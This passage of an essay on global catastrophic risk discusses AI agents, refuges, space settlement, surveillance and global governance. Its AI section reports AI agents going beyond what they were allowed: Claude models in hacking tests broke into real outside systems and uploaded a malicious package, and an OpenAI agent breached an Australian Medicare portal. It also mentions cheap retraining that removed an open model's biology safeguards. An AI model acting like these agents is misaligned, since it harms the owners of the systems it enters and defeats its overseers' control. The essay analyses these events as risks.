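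AI models are also shared code. If many employers screen job applicants with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them, whereas a hundred human recruiters would make different mistakes.

### AI as an agent

An AI agent can carry out a series of actions on its own, and may affect systems that nobody intended it to reach. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a type of site from which many organizations download the same code.

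Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judges the behaviour to be misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which is somewhat reassuring but makes little difference to people whose computers an agent has broken into.

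In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An American company's product had entered an Australian public system, apparently without anyone in either country deciding that it should.

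With AI agents, the number of people who must intend a worldwide effect could fall to zero, though people still have to build the agents and give them work. So far, each incident involving agents has been local. But if agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and go badly wrong in one task in a million, there will be 100 incidents a day. And since copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, an unusual event that affected all of them could cause many failures at once.

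### Power or control?

Nielsen thinks the main problem with AI is that it will help people find recipes for ruin, even if it always obeys its user. The market rewards companies for supplying the deep understanding of nature from which such recipes would come. Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that escape human control, a danger Nielsen accepts but treats as a special case.

Nielsen has little faith in safeguards built into the models. One research group needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be much more helpful with dangerous biology. He compares building such safeguards to trying to make matches that cannot start a harmful fire. Societies left matches as they were and relied on building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades. In the United States alone, this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen thinks AI calls for a similar effort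 and that nobody has an adequate plan for one. He also worries that making AI more obedient makes it more useful, and so speeds up the discovery of new dangers.

One possible reply is that a well-designed AI could recognize a dangerous technology early and decline to develop it, but this would work only if every sufficiently capable AI declined. A harder objection to answer is that AI systems could deprive people of necessities without inventing anything, if they came to run power grids, factories and large numbers of robots. The danger would then come from how much people had handed over to them, and keeping AI under control would matter even if it never developed a dangerous technology.

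Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less alarmed. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to notice and correct failures.

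They agree with Nielsen that safeguards inside a model can't provide most of the protection. When someone requests a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter or a bank can often stop the fraud later. They want governments to strengthen these ordinary defences, which would help whatever AI turns out to be capable of. They disagree with Nielsen about speed, and about whether AI will uncover dangers that ordinary defences can't help with.

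The PHP episode mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI made an old, neglected problem urgent, but defenders, who had the same tools, learned of it first. Patches, firewalls, temporary closures and some luck prevented a disaster. Nothing AI has found in software so far resembles a recipe for ruin.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is less convincing. Slow adoption protects people from the systems they adopt themselves, but the Australian government did not have to adopt an AI agent for one to get into its portal. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while defences spread only as fast as ordinary organizations adopt them. When the PHP patches appeared, Greig reports, at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions too old to receive updates. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to establish that a system is reliable before trusting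 it with anything important, but Anthropic's models broke into real systems during the tests themselves.

The same episode supports Nielsen's complaint that nobody is paid enough to make the outside world safe. Millions of organizations relied on PHP, but only a few developers knew its core well enough to repair it, and they had many other duties. In its account of the flaws, the foundation asked the organizations that depend on PHP for more support. Nielsen's larger fear, that a far more capable AI will find something much worse, remains untested. He is thinking mainly of discoveries in biology and physics, where there may be no patch to send out or backup to restore.

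## Containment, refuges and settlement beyond Earth

When a failure can't be patched or restored from a backup, how far the harm spreads matters a great deal. Countries can try a new technique one at a time if it can ruin only the country that uses it. After the first failure, the others can abandon the technique and help the survivors rebuild, but if the harm spreads, that failure can ruin them all.

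### Trial and error

*Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* by the political scientist Wildavsky (1979), attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee of safety. He wrote it four days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued that people make technologies safe largely by learning from their failures, and that the steam engine would never have passed a test that required guaranteed safety. He distinguished *anticipation*, which prevents harm, from *resilience*, the capacity to recover from it. He wanted some of both, but warned that guarding against every imaginable danger uses up the resources people need for dangers nobody imagined. He also wanted variety, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry.

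In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that learning from error fails when harm spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They call such harm *ruin*, by analogy with a gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. Small risks of ruin compound, and proof that they were real comes too late to be useful. Taleb and colleagues would therefore put the burden of proof on anyone proposing an action that might cause worldwide ruin, while accepting the usual weighing of costs and benefits for local dangers.

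Taleb and colleagues explain the survival of life on Earth partly by locality. Natural variation produces many failures, but oceans, deserts and mountains keep most of them from spreading. Harmful mutations and farmers' crop-breeding mistakes usually die out near where they arose, but a genetically modified crop can cover much of the world's farmland before anyone has seen its long-term effects. Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict such crops but judge small amounts of nuclear energy case by case, because reactor accidents do regional damage.

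Wildavsky had already conceded much of this. He and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The remaining dispute is over which technologies carry that risk.

The rule that Taleb and colleagues propose also has a flaw, because it gives no answer when using a technology and refusing it both carry some chance of ruin. They treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs any benefit. But a ban on modified crops might, with a tiny probability, leave the world without a plant that could resist some future blight, which puts an infinite loss on both sides. Treating the loss as very large but finite would allow a comparison, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities, which they hoped to avoid.

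### Three barriers

Engineers contain failures in a power grid with automatic switches that disconnect a line or a region when its voltage or frequency leaves a safe range. On 28 April 2025 a rise in voltage made power stations in Spain shut down one after another. Nothing stopped the failure from spreading within the peninsula, and within seconds almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. Switches cut the lines to France, so the rest of Europe was barely affected, apart from a small area near the border. France and Morocco then supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid.

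Permanent separation can also make it harder to get help from outside. Texas keeps its grid almost entirely separate from its neighbours' grids, so when a winter storm disabled its power stations in February 2021, it could import very little electricity. Millions of homes lost power, many of them for days, and more than 200 people died.

The biological equivalent is quarantine. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa strictly controlled arriving ships, and nobody died of the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, officials let passengers from an infected steamer come ashore, and about a fifth of the population died. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* concludes that strict quarantine delayed the disease's arrival or kept it out in at least four places.

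Closing a border is expensive. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* finds that it can be worthwhile in a very severe pandemic, but that the disease has to be deadlier to justify it if the closure is long or if lost trade is counted. According to *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, relatively few island nations could keep the disease out just by reducing the number of travellers. Strict border controls can also fail. New Zealand kept Covid-19 out for most of 2020 and early 2021, until an infection from Sydney started an outbreak that it could not eliminate. The delay still allowed most New Zealanders to be vaccinated before the virus was widespread.

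The simplest barrier for a computer is an *air gap*, which means not connecting it to any outside network. Someone has to carry in every file and update by hand, so the work is slow and the software is often old. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had an air gap, but the Stuxnet worm crossed it, probably on a USB stick. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers around the world. It did them little harm only because its makers had programmed it to attack one particular arrangement of centrifuges.

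### Why people connect things anyway

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one that also relies on satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If each thing a farm depends on has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, a farm that needs three of them has about a 3 per cent chance of trouble, while one that needs 50 has a chance of nearly 40 per cent, unless it has substitutes.

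Farmers and firms accept this because they produce more in normal years when their systems are connected, and bear only part of the loss in a bad year. Suppose cutting a link would cost a firm $1 million a year and remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a failure. That failure would cost the firm $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. Cutting the link would reduce the firm's expected losses by only $100,000 a year, so the firm keeps it. It would reduce the world's expected losses by about $10 million a year.

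Even firms that try to protect themselves may not know what they depend on. Carmakers bought their metallic paints from several suppliers, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all the suppliers got a pigment from the same factory. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can make matters worse, because it makes small failures rarer, so people build larger and more tangled systems before a weakness shows.

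His full hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a complete collapse is nearly certain. This requires efficient technologies to remain the fragile ones. He acknowledges exceptions, such as computer networks, which engineers designed to survive the loss of some parts. The argument about incentives holds even if the full hypothesis is wrong.

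### Islands and shelters

Even if people will not separate their systems in advance, some places might be separate enough to survive when the rest fail. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for island nations that could keep an industrial society going after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact had dimmed the sun. Of 38 island nations, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still produce 2,200 kilocalories of food per person per day in the most severe nuclear winter. They then compared the more promising islands on 13 criteria, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, health security and education, and averaged the rankings.

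| | Food in a severe nuclear winter (kcal per person per day) | Energy self-sufficiency | Average ranking among eight island nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 320% | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 76% | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 3,486 | 88% | 2.8 |
| Indonesia | 1,854 | 184% | 4.4 |
| Mauritius | 1,948 | 16% | 4.7 |
| Philippines | 979 | 49% | 5.8 |

(These are preliminary figures. Boyd and Wilson revised some of them for publication but kept their conclusions.)

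Averaging a country's scores hides its weakest point, because good schools can't make up for a lack of tractor fuel. New Zealand ranks second, and its milk powder exports alone could supply about 90 per cent of its people's calories in a nuclear winter. But it no longer has a refinery, and its farms depend on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Wilson worries about "a false security for New Zealand". He and Boyd think a country cut off from trade could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming.

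A place that is safe from one danger may be exposed to another. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on nuclear war, asteroids, eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, and concludes that nowhere is resilient against all of them. Islands did well in the Covid-19 pandemic, with about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people compared with 194 elsewhere, although their health systems were generally weaker. But New Zealand lies in a zone where solar storms are more likely to damage power grids. Smallholders who use little fertilizer would still have food if industry collapsed, but a country with little industry can't easily make medicines or spare parts.

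Jehn and colleagues rate Australia as the most resilient country, although its alliance with the United States might make it a target and it would still need trade. They based this partly on how often the literature names each country as resilient, so they offer it as an illustration rather than a firm ranking.

Governments can also build refuges. Switzerland has shelter space for nearly its whole population, but the shelters are for days or weeks of fallout, not years of failed harvests. At 2,200 kilocalories a day, a person needs about 240 kilograms of grain a year. A refuge for 1,000 people could store a five-year supply of about 1,200 tonnes in a warehouse. Five years' supply for nine million Swiss would be more than 10 million tonnes. Against a pandemic, a refuge works only if its occupants enter before the infection reaches them, so it might need a permanent crew working in shifts.

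The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, the best-known built refuge, stores spare copies of seeds from collections around the world inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. When war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew their copies from the vault in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. This worked because most of the world was still functioning, with aircraft to carry the seeds and safe fields to plant them in.

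A refuge also does little to prevent a catastrophe. One that protected a million people would hold about 0.01 per cent of humanity, far too few to keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold. A refuge instead reduces the chance that everyone dies or that the survivors can't rebuild.

### A second world

If technology has outgrown the Earth, people could settle beyond it. Von Neumann's safety factor was territorial expansion, and the solar system has plenty of uninhabited territory. Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, argues in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that a nuclear war, an asteroid or a runaway technology could wipe out a humanity confined to Earth. If there were self-sufficient settlements elsewhere, the same event would be terrible, but humanity would survive, and the settlers could later repopulate the Earth and restore some of its species.

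This protection would take a long time to arrive. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* gives a lower bound of 100 years for building a Martian colony able to feed a million people. The colony would need more than food to be independent, since even New Zealand, which has air, soil and rain, can't manage without imports.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would make human extinction more likely. *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016) is an interview in which he predicts that people spread across the planets would form a "solar archipelago" of separate worlds, much like the Earth before globalization. They would have no common authority and might eventually become different species. He sees no reason to expect them to avoid the rivalries that states have always had, and their ordinary civilian technology could do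 far more damage than nuclear weapons. People on Earth would probably unite under a harsh central government to protect themselves. He therefore regards cheaper access to space as similar to cheaper uranium enrichment.

His main example of a new means of destruction is "planetoid bombs", a phrase quoted in *Should We Boldly Go?*, Law & Liberty's review of the book. An asteroid one kilometre across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 65,000 megatons, more than 4,000 times as much as Castle Bravo. Anyone who can push such an asteroid off a collision course might also be able to push one onto it. Natural impacts of that size happen about once every 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance per century. If the ability to move asteroids made a deliberate impact more likely than that, people would be safer without it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* notes that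 astronomers have already tracked the vast majority of dangerous asteroids, so the natural risk in the near future is probably even lower.

The Space Review article answers that asteroids make poor weapons. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so delaying an asteroid by a few minutes is enough to make it miss, while hitting the Earth requires precise control over many years. Observers would probably notice the change of course in time to reverse it. Nuclear weapons are smaller, quicker and easier to hide. These drawbacks would deter a military commander, but they matter less to someone who wants to kill everyone and is willing to wait. A better protection against such a person is that moving a large asteroid would, at least at first, take the resources of a state or a very large company. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, adds that the same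 equipment could deflect an incoming asteroid, so the danger might be greatest during a limited period.

Globus and Deudney may both be partly right, because settlement could make human extinction less likely while making people on Earth less safe. Suppose that each of two worlds has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of losing its whole population, and that having two worlds adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone on both. Settling the second world then cuts the chance of human extinction in a century from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but raises the chance that everyone on Earth dies from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. For settlement to make extinction more likely, as Deudney claims, the added chance of such a war would have to exceed about 1 per cent, and nobody has a sound way to estimate that chance.

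Deudney would postpone settlement for at least several centuries. Milligan sees no realistic way to get governments and companies to agree to that, however great the risk.

### Would either world strike first?

In *Dark Skies*, Deudney expects space settlement to create an "extremely offense dominant" system. Others go further and predict that people on Earth and Mars would both feel pressure to attack first, because neither side could tell what weapons the other had developed.

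Suppose one world expects the other to attack with probability p, and the other could still retaliate after a first strike with probability r. If an attack and a retaliation would be equally bad, striking first reduces the expected damage only when r is less than p. A government that put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of disarming its rival.

Distance makes that difficult. The usual journey between the planets takes around seven months, so people who saw a fleet coming could launch all their weapons long before it arrived. A US president facing a missile attack may have less than ten minutes to respond. Secrecy would also be less complete than the prediction assumes, because a spy's radio message would take at most 22 minutes to travel between the planets.

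But a long journey gives no warning if the weapon looks like ordinary traffic. A 1,000-tonne freighter that failed to brake and hit Mars at 6 kilometres a second would release about as much energy as 4 kilotons of TNT, more than the Halifax explosion, and a town under domes might not survive it. Attackers could also hide bombs in cargo or park them in orbit years in advance. The settlers could insist on inspecting every ship far from the planet, though this would hamper trade somewhat. The pressure to strike first depends less on the distance between the worlds than on how much traffic there is and whether each side could retaliate after a surprise attack. A young colony would struggle to retaliate because everyone would be in a few buildings.

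### What distance would stop

| Danger arising on Earth | Would distance protect a self-sufficient settlement on Mars? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, an asteroid impact or a giant eruption | Yes |
| A pandemic | Probably, since the voyage is a seven-month quarantine, unless the germ lies dormant or travels in cargo |
| A gene drive or an invasive species | Yes, outside the settlement's own farms |
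| Malicious software | No, because it can arrive by radio |
| Instructions for a cheap and terrible weapon | No, for the same reason |
| A hostile AI system | Only if it could send neither a ship nor a harmful message |
| War between settlers, or their own mistakes | No |

If people settled another planet, physical harm would mostly stay on one planet, but anything people can write down could travel between the two at the speed of light. The Space Review article suggests that millions of kilometres of vacuum might hold back even an artificial superintelligence, and that researchers could do dangerous work in isolated stations and destroy them if necessary. This isolation would help contain microbes but would be much less effective against AI, because radio signals can cross a vacuum. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney expects settlement to increase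 the danger from AI, since Earth could not stop a distant colony from building an unsafe system.

Settlers could isolate themselves like an air-gapped computer by refusing all data from Earth. They would then have to write their own software, design their own medicines and find their own errors, with perhaps a million people to do the work that eight billion do on Earth.

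## Restriction, defence, surveillance and global government as answers

Settling other planets would get around the second premise of the modern argument, that the planet does not grow. The other answers address different premises. Restricting materials and knowledge would limit how many people can cause a worldwide catastrophe. Surveillance is meant to catch the few who would cause one, even if many people can. Better defences and a global government would each falsify part of the fifth premise, that protection and coordination do not keep pace.

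### Keeping the ingredients scarce

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restriction can work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution, also still in force, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from private groups.

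Synthetic DNA is the nearest biological equivalent to plutonium. A laboratory can email a sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. Many large firms voluntarily screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is, but the law is patchy. In 2024 the US government published rules under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from firms that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union, which the Parliament and the member states then had to negotiate. A customer rejected by one firm can still try another in a country that doesn't require screening.

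Bostrom goes further, suggesting that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine. He would also license amateur biologists and require background checks for staff in some laboratories.

Access to AI models is harder to restrict. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids a company from publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Nielsen cites Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its makers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model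 is very bad at generating human viruses. But they released the model and its training code openly, and they acknowledge that further training might undo the precaution. Gene therapists have a good reason to undo it, since they use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells.

The machines that make computer chips may be easier to control. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the equipment for printing the most advanced chips. The United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen thinks catching up might take well over a decade. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If better algorithms reduced it by two-thirds every year, a group with a hundredth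 of a leading developer's computing power could match that developer's current model in a little over four years.

Some people will evade a ban, but Nielsen replies that people are right to have house locks even though these don't stop a determined burglar. If 10,000 people can each cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the risk over a century is 63 per cent. A ban that only a tenth of them evade cuts it to 9.5 per cent, assuming the evaders are no more dangerous than the rest. Tabarrok, in a critique of Bostrom, expects them to be more dangerous. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would bind General Electric and Hitachi, which want to make reactor fuel, but would hardly affect North Korea. If everyone who would do harm evades the ban, it doesn't reduce the risk at all.

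### Defences that anyone can use

In 2024 Vitalik Buterin told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of AI causing a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. He also feared that people would respond by giving all the power to one organization, creating "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". His programme, *d/acc*, aims to avoid both outcomes by speeding up technologies that protect people and making them available to everyone. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" has several meanings, including defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential" progress, meaning faster progress in some technologies than in others (description of Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel*, 2024). The programme covers fields such as protection from disease, secure software, physical resilience and ways for the public to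 work out what is true.

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin adds a reason for spreading know-how. Distance used to limit large institutions as well as weapons. Empires and companies became harder to run as they spread, which helped keep any one of them from taking over everything. Technology has largely removed that limit, so he argues that societies now have to spread know-how deliberately. One way is to ban non-compete agreements, because employees who move to a competitor take their tacit knowledge with them.

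The danger of one institution taking over depends on whether progress is faster than exponential. In the interview, Buterin pointed out that if all AI developers improve exponentially at the same rate, a developer that is 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. For example, if a developer's capability x speeds up its own growth so that dx/dt = x², a developer that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity after about 0.91 units of time, when a rival that started at 1 has only reached 11. No real technology grows without limit, but a small head start could still become decisive.

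The main advantage of d/acc is that it is worth doing even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. Clean indoor air would prevent ordinary influenza, and a country can clean its air without anyone else's agreement. Tabarrok argues more generally for faster research, supposing that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. If Bostrom's urn held one black ball and its antidote, a civilization that drew them one at a time would have a 50 per cent chance of drawing the black ball first. A civilization that drew both at once would never face the danger unprotected. If the antidote comes later, faster research shortens the wait. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is 18 per cent over a 20-year wait and about 10 per cent over a 10-year wait.

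This works only if the antidotes speed up as much as the dangers. Nielsen doubts they would, because defending against a new threat often requires a response from the whole of society, and institutions change more slowly than technology.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought President Reagan's planned missile shield would make nuclear war more likely, since a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the other side. Buterin insists that protection be open to everyone, which addresses the problem with the vaccine but not the one with the shield. In 2002 Bostrom counted both surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase it unless people design it very differently.

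The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* rejects d/acc because it would have to work against every cheap weapon, and a single exception could be fatal. It concedes that defenders can win in some fields, such as cryptography, but doubts they could against mirror life. It also claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats, while the cost of attack grows only linearly, since attackers can release two diseases at once. That seems too pessimistic. An attacker with ten diseases could release them, singly or together, in 1,023 ways, but one good mask works against all the airborne ones.

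Buterin has said that an advantage for attackers in one field is not a failure by itself. This is a good answer for weapons with a short reach, but a much weaker one for something contagious.

### Safety that nobody sells

Passengers notice plane crashes immediately, and Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. But protection from a pandemic is a public good, so a company that provided it would struggle to charge for it. Nielsen observes that both Bostrom and Buterin leave open how to make protective technology profitable.

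Governments can respond with treaties, laws or money, and it helps if some firm stands to gain. Nielsen notes that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported replacing them after some hesitation. It had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and expected to sell them. Nielsen wonders whether the ozone agreements would have succeeded if Du Pont had opposed them.

Another approach is to charge companies for the risks they impose on others. Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. Buterin prefers legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025).

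Liability works less well than a tax when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $500 million could spend $1 million a year to remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of doing $10 billion of damage to others. A court could take at most $500 million from it, so the expected penalty is only $500,000 a year, and the firm saves money by doing nothing. A tax equal to the expected damage would cost the firm $10 million a year, so it would spend the $1 million to remove the risk. But officials would have to estimate the 0.1 per cent chance in advance, and the firm would have a strong incentive to dispute their figure.

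### Watching everyone

The fourth premise of the modern argument is that some of the people who are able to do harm will do it. Bostrom shows why trying to change what people want would achieve little against a weapon that individuals can use. Suppose 1,000 people would use such a weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilization is unknown but equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. With 1,000 willing people, disaster is certain. With 500, disaster is avoided only if the number needed is above 500, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/3, or about 10 per cent. Halving the number of willing people therefore removes only about a tenth of the risk. If the range extended in the same way to a million, and a million people were willing at first, halving them would remove about a twentieth.

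Bostrom therefore turns to *preventive policing*, which means stopping people while they are still preparing. He imagines an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and Bostrom thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

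Surveillance on this scale has one advantage over restriction. Officials have to know which materials are dangerous before they can restrict them, but if they were already watching everybody, they could start looking for a new weapon on the day someone discovered it.

Surveillance would have to be extremely accurate. If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, there are about 8,000 plotters worldwide, and a system that catches 99.9 per cent of them misses eight. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year, that is about eight million people, or 1,000 for every plotter it catches. Most of these people might only have to answer a few questions. In the "easy nukes" story, Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few major cities the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The world might survive eight undetected plotters if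 each could destroy one city, but not if each could kill billions.

Governments also could not wait to see whether they need such a system, because building it would take years and Bostrom imagines a case in which the warning comes only hours or days ahead. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever takes power next. He says repeatedly that he is pointing out a reason for stronger policing, not recommending the Panopticon all things considered, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is.

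Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could protect people from catastrophe while leaving them at least as free as they are now. He calls this *provably beneficial surveillance*. He uses "provably" loosely, to cover mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards where it isn't. One ingredient might be homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A DNA company could then check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the order. Researchers are also working on ways for a nuclear inspector to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works.

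Nielsen is hopeful because hardly anyone has tried to make surveillance humane. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and face no competition, so there is plenty to improve. He is also struck that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet has done people relatively little harm. He doesn't offer Apple as a model, and he finds it puzzling that things have not gone much worse. In 2026 he still wrote that nobody knows how to build a system that is humane by design.

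Encryption can limit what the people doing the surveillance see, but someone still has to decide what they may look for. A program that searches encrypted files for weapon designs could search them for the name of a banned political party after one change to its list of search terms. Any safeguard would therefore have to cover the list too, which is as much a political problem as a mathematical one.

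### One authority over every state

Good domestic policing doesn't stop governments from threatening one another, and Bostrom thinks it may make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have been between states with firm control over their own people. His second remedy is a global authority strong enough to overrule states when the survival of civilization is at stake. If a new weapon gave each state a reason to strike first, the authority could order them all to dismantle it and could send inspectors, or it could keep a few of the weapons itself in case someone cheated.

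Complete policing would also require a global authority. If releasing a germ once could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He wants the authority to have only the powers that such emergencies require. In theory, he adds, a single dominant superpower could impose the rules instead.

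It isn't clear how such an authority would come about. Bostrom notes that the superpowers could have greatly reduced the danger of nuclear war and saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their weapons, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Von Neumann pointed out in 1955 that states would hand over that much power only if they had already settled the conflicts that make it necessary.

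Bostrom's own list of dangers includes a world government that adopts a bad ideology and never allows anyone to show that there is a better way. Tabarrok, who is much more critical of the idea, points out that governments have come closer than anyone else to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15 per cent of humanity, since the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth. He also thinks Bostrom confuses the power to solve a problem with the will to do so. States already have the power to stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but most still subsidize them. A world government would have a motive to suppress any invention that threatened its position, while developing the most dangerous ones for its own use. Tabarrok also regards the Panopticon, an AI system that would watch everybody and could summon armed police, as a disaster in itself.

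Tabarrok accepts a milder policy of closer international oversight of a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Bostrom also suggests starting with limited measures of this kind. They disagree mainly about whether such measures would be enough.

### Collapse without a culprit

This policing would not help against the collapse that Manheim fears in the fragile world hypothesis, because nobody in that scenario intends harm. He argues that growing fragility leads to collapse only if people can no longer go back to simpler methods and each failure either sets off others or strikes many systems at once. Software already shows how the ability to go back can be lost. An old program often runs only inside an emulator, a newer program that imitates the old computer, so using the old program still depends on newer software.

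Manheim wants research funders to favour technologies that make systems more resilient. Living things are a better guide to resilience than most engineering. Several species usually do each job in an ecosystem, so if a disease kills one, the others can carry on. Engineers tend to install a second copy of the same machine, which has the same faults, and programmers are taught to remove duplicate code. The danger would shrink if societies became rich enough to easily afford spare capacity everywhere, or if weaknesses became easy to find in advance.

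Some measures against malicious use make this problem worse. If four firms made all the world's synthetic DNA, officials could easily monitor the customers, but a fire or cyberattack at one of those firms might delay vaccine research during a pandemic. A worldwide surveillance network would also run on shared software, with all its weaknesses.

| Answer | Premise it attacks | What it requires | Main way of failing |
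|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Fewer people are needed | An ingredient, machine or service that is hard to replace | The ingredient is common, or people can copy it |
| Open defences (d/acc) | Defence does not keep pace | Protection that arrives in time and that someone will pay for | One weapon that nothing can stop |
| Taxes, liability and public money | Defence does not keep pace | A fair estimate of harm that has not happened yet | Firms dispute the estimate until it is too late |
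| Preventive policing | Some of those able to act will do harm | Monitoring of almost everyone, set up in advance | It misses one plotter, or a tyrant takes it over |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | Some of those able to act will do harm | Designs that nobody has yet worked out | Whoever controls the list of forbidden things abuses it |
| Global government | Coordination does not keep pace | States that give up their veto on matters of survival | They never agree, or the government itself goes wrong |
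| Resilience | Defence does not keep pace | Spare capacity and a variety of systems | Competitors who do without them have lower costs |

### Spread power or concentrate it?

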